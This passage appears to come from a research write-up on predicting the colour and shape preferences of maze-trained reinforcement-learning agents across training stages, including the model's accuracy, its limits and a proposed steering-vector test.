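The second row reproduces three patterns that the researchers saw in real agents. Red keeps its value after the second stage, the repeated feature gets stronger, and black gains less than it would have without the earlier training. Given a choice between a red ring and a black diamond, the agent in this example would take the ring with probability e² / (e² + e¹ + 1), or 67%, even though its latest goal was black.

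The full method has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted behaviour better than every alternative model the researchers tried. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. It also predicted the effect of distractors when fitted only to agents trained without them.

A version of the method that ignored the order of training was almost as accurate, although reversing two stages could change a real agent's preferences considerably. The researchers used only mazes, one type of network and one learning algorithm, and they trained each agent once.

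Good predictions support the view that these agents behave as if they valued particular colours and shapes. They don't show that any agent's network contains ten corresponding directions, because the ten numbers belong to the simulation. Steering could test for such directions, for example by computing a contrast vector for crosses in one agent and adding it during the choice tests. If the vector represents the value of crosses, it should make the agent choose crosses of every colour more often, including green ones that were never a goal, and leave its choices between other shapes unchanged.
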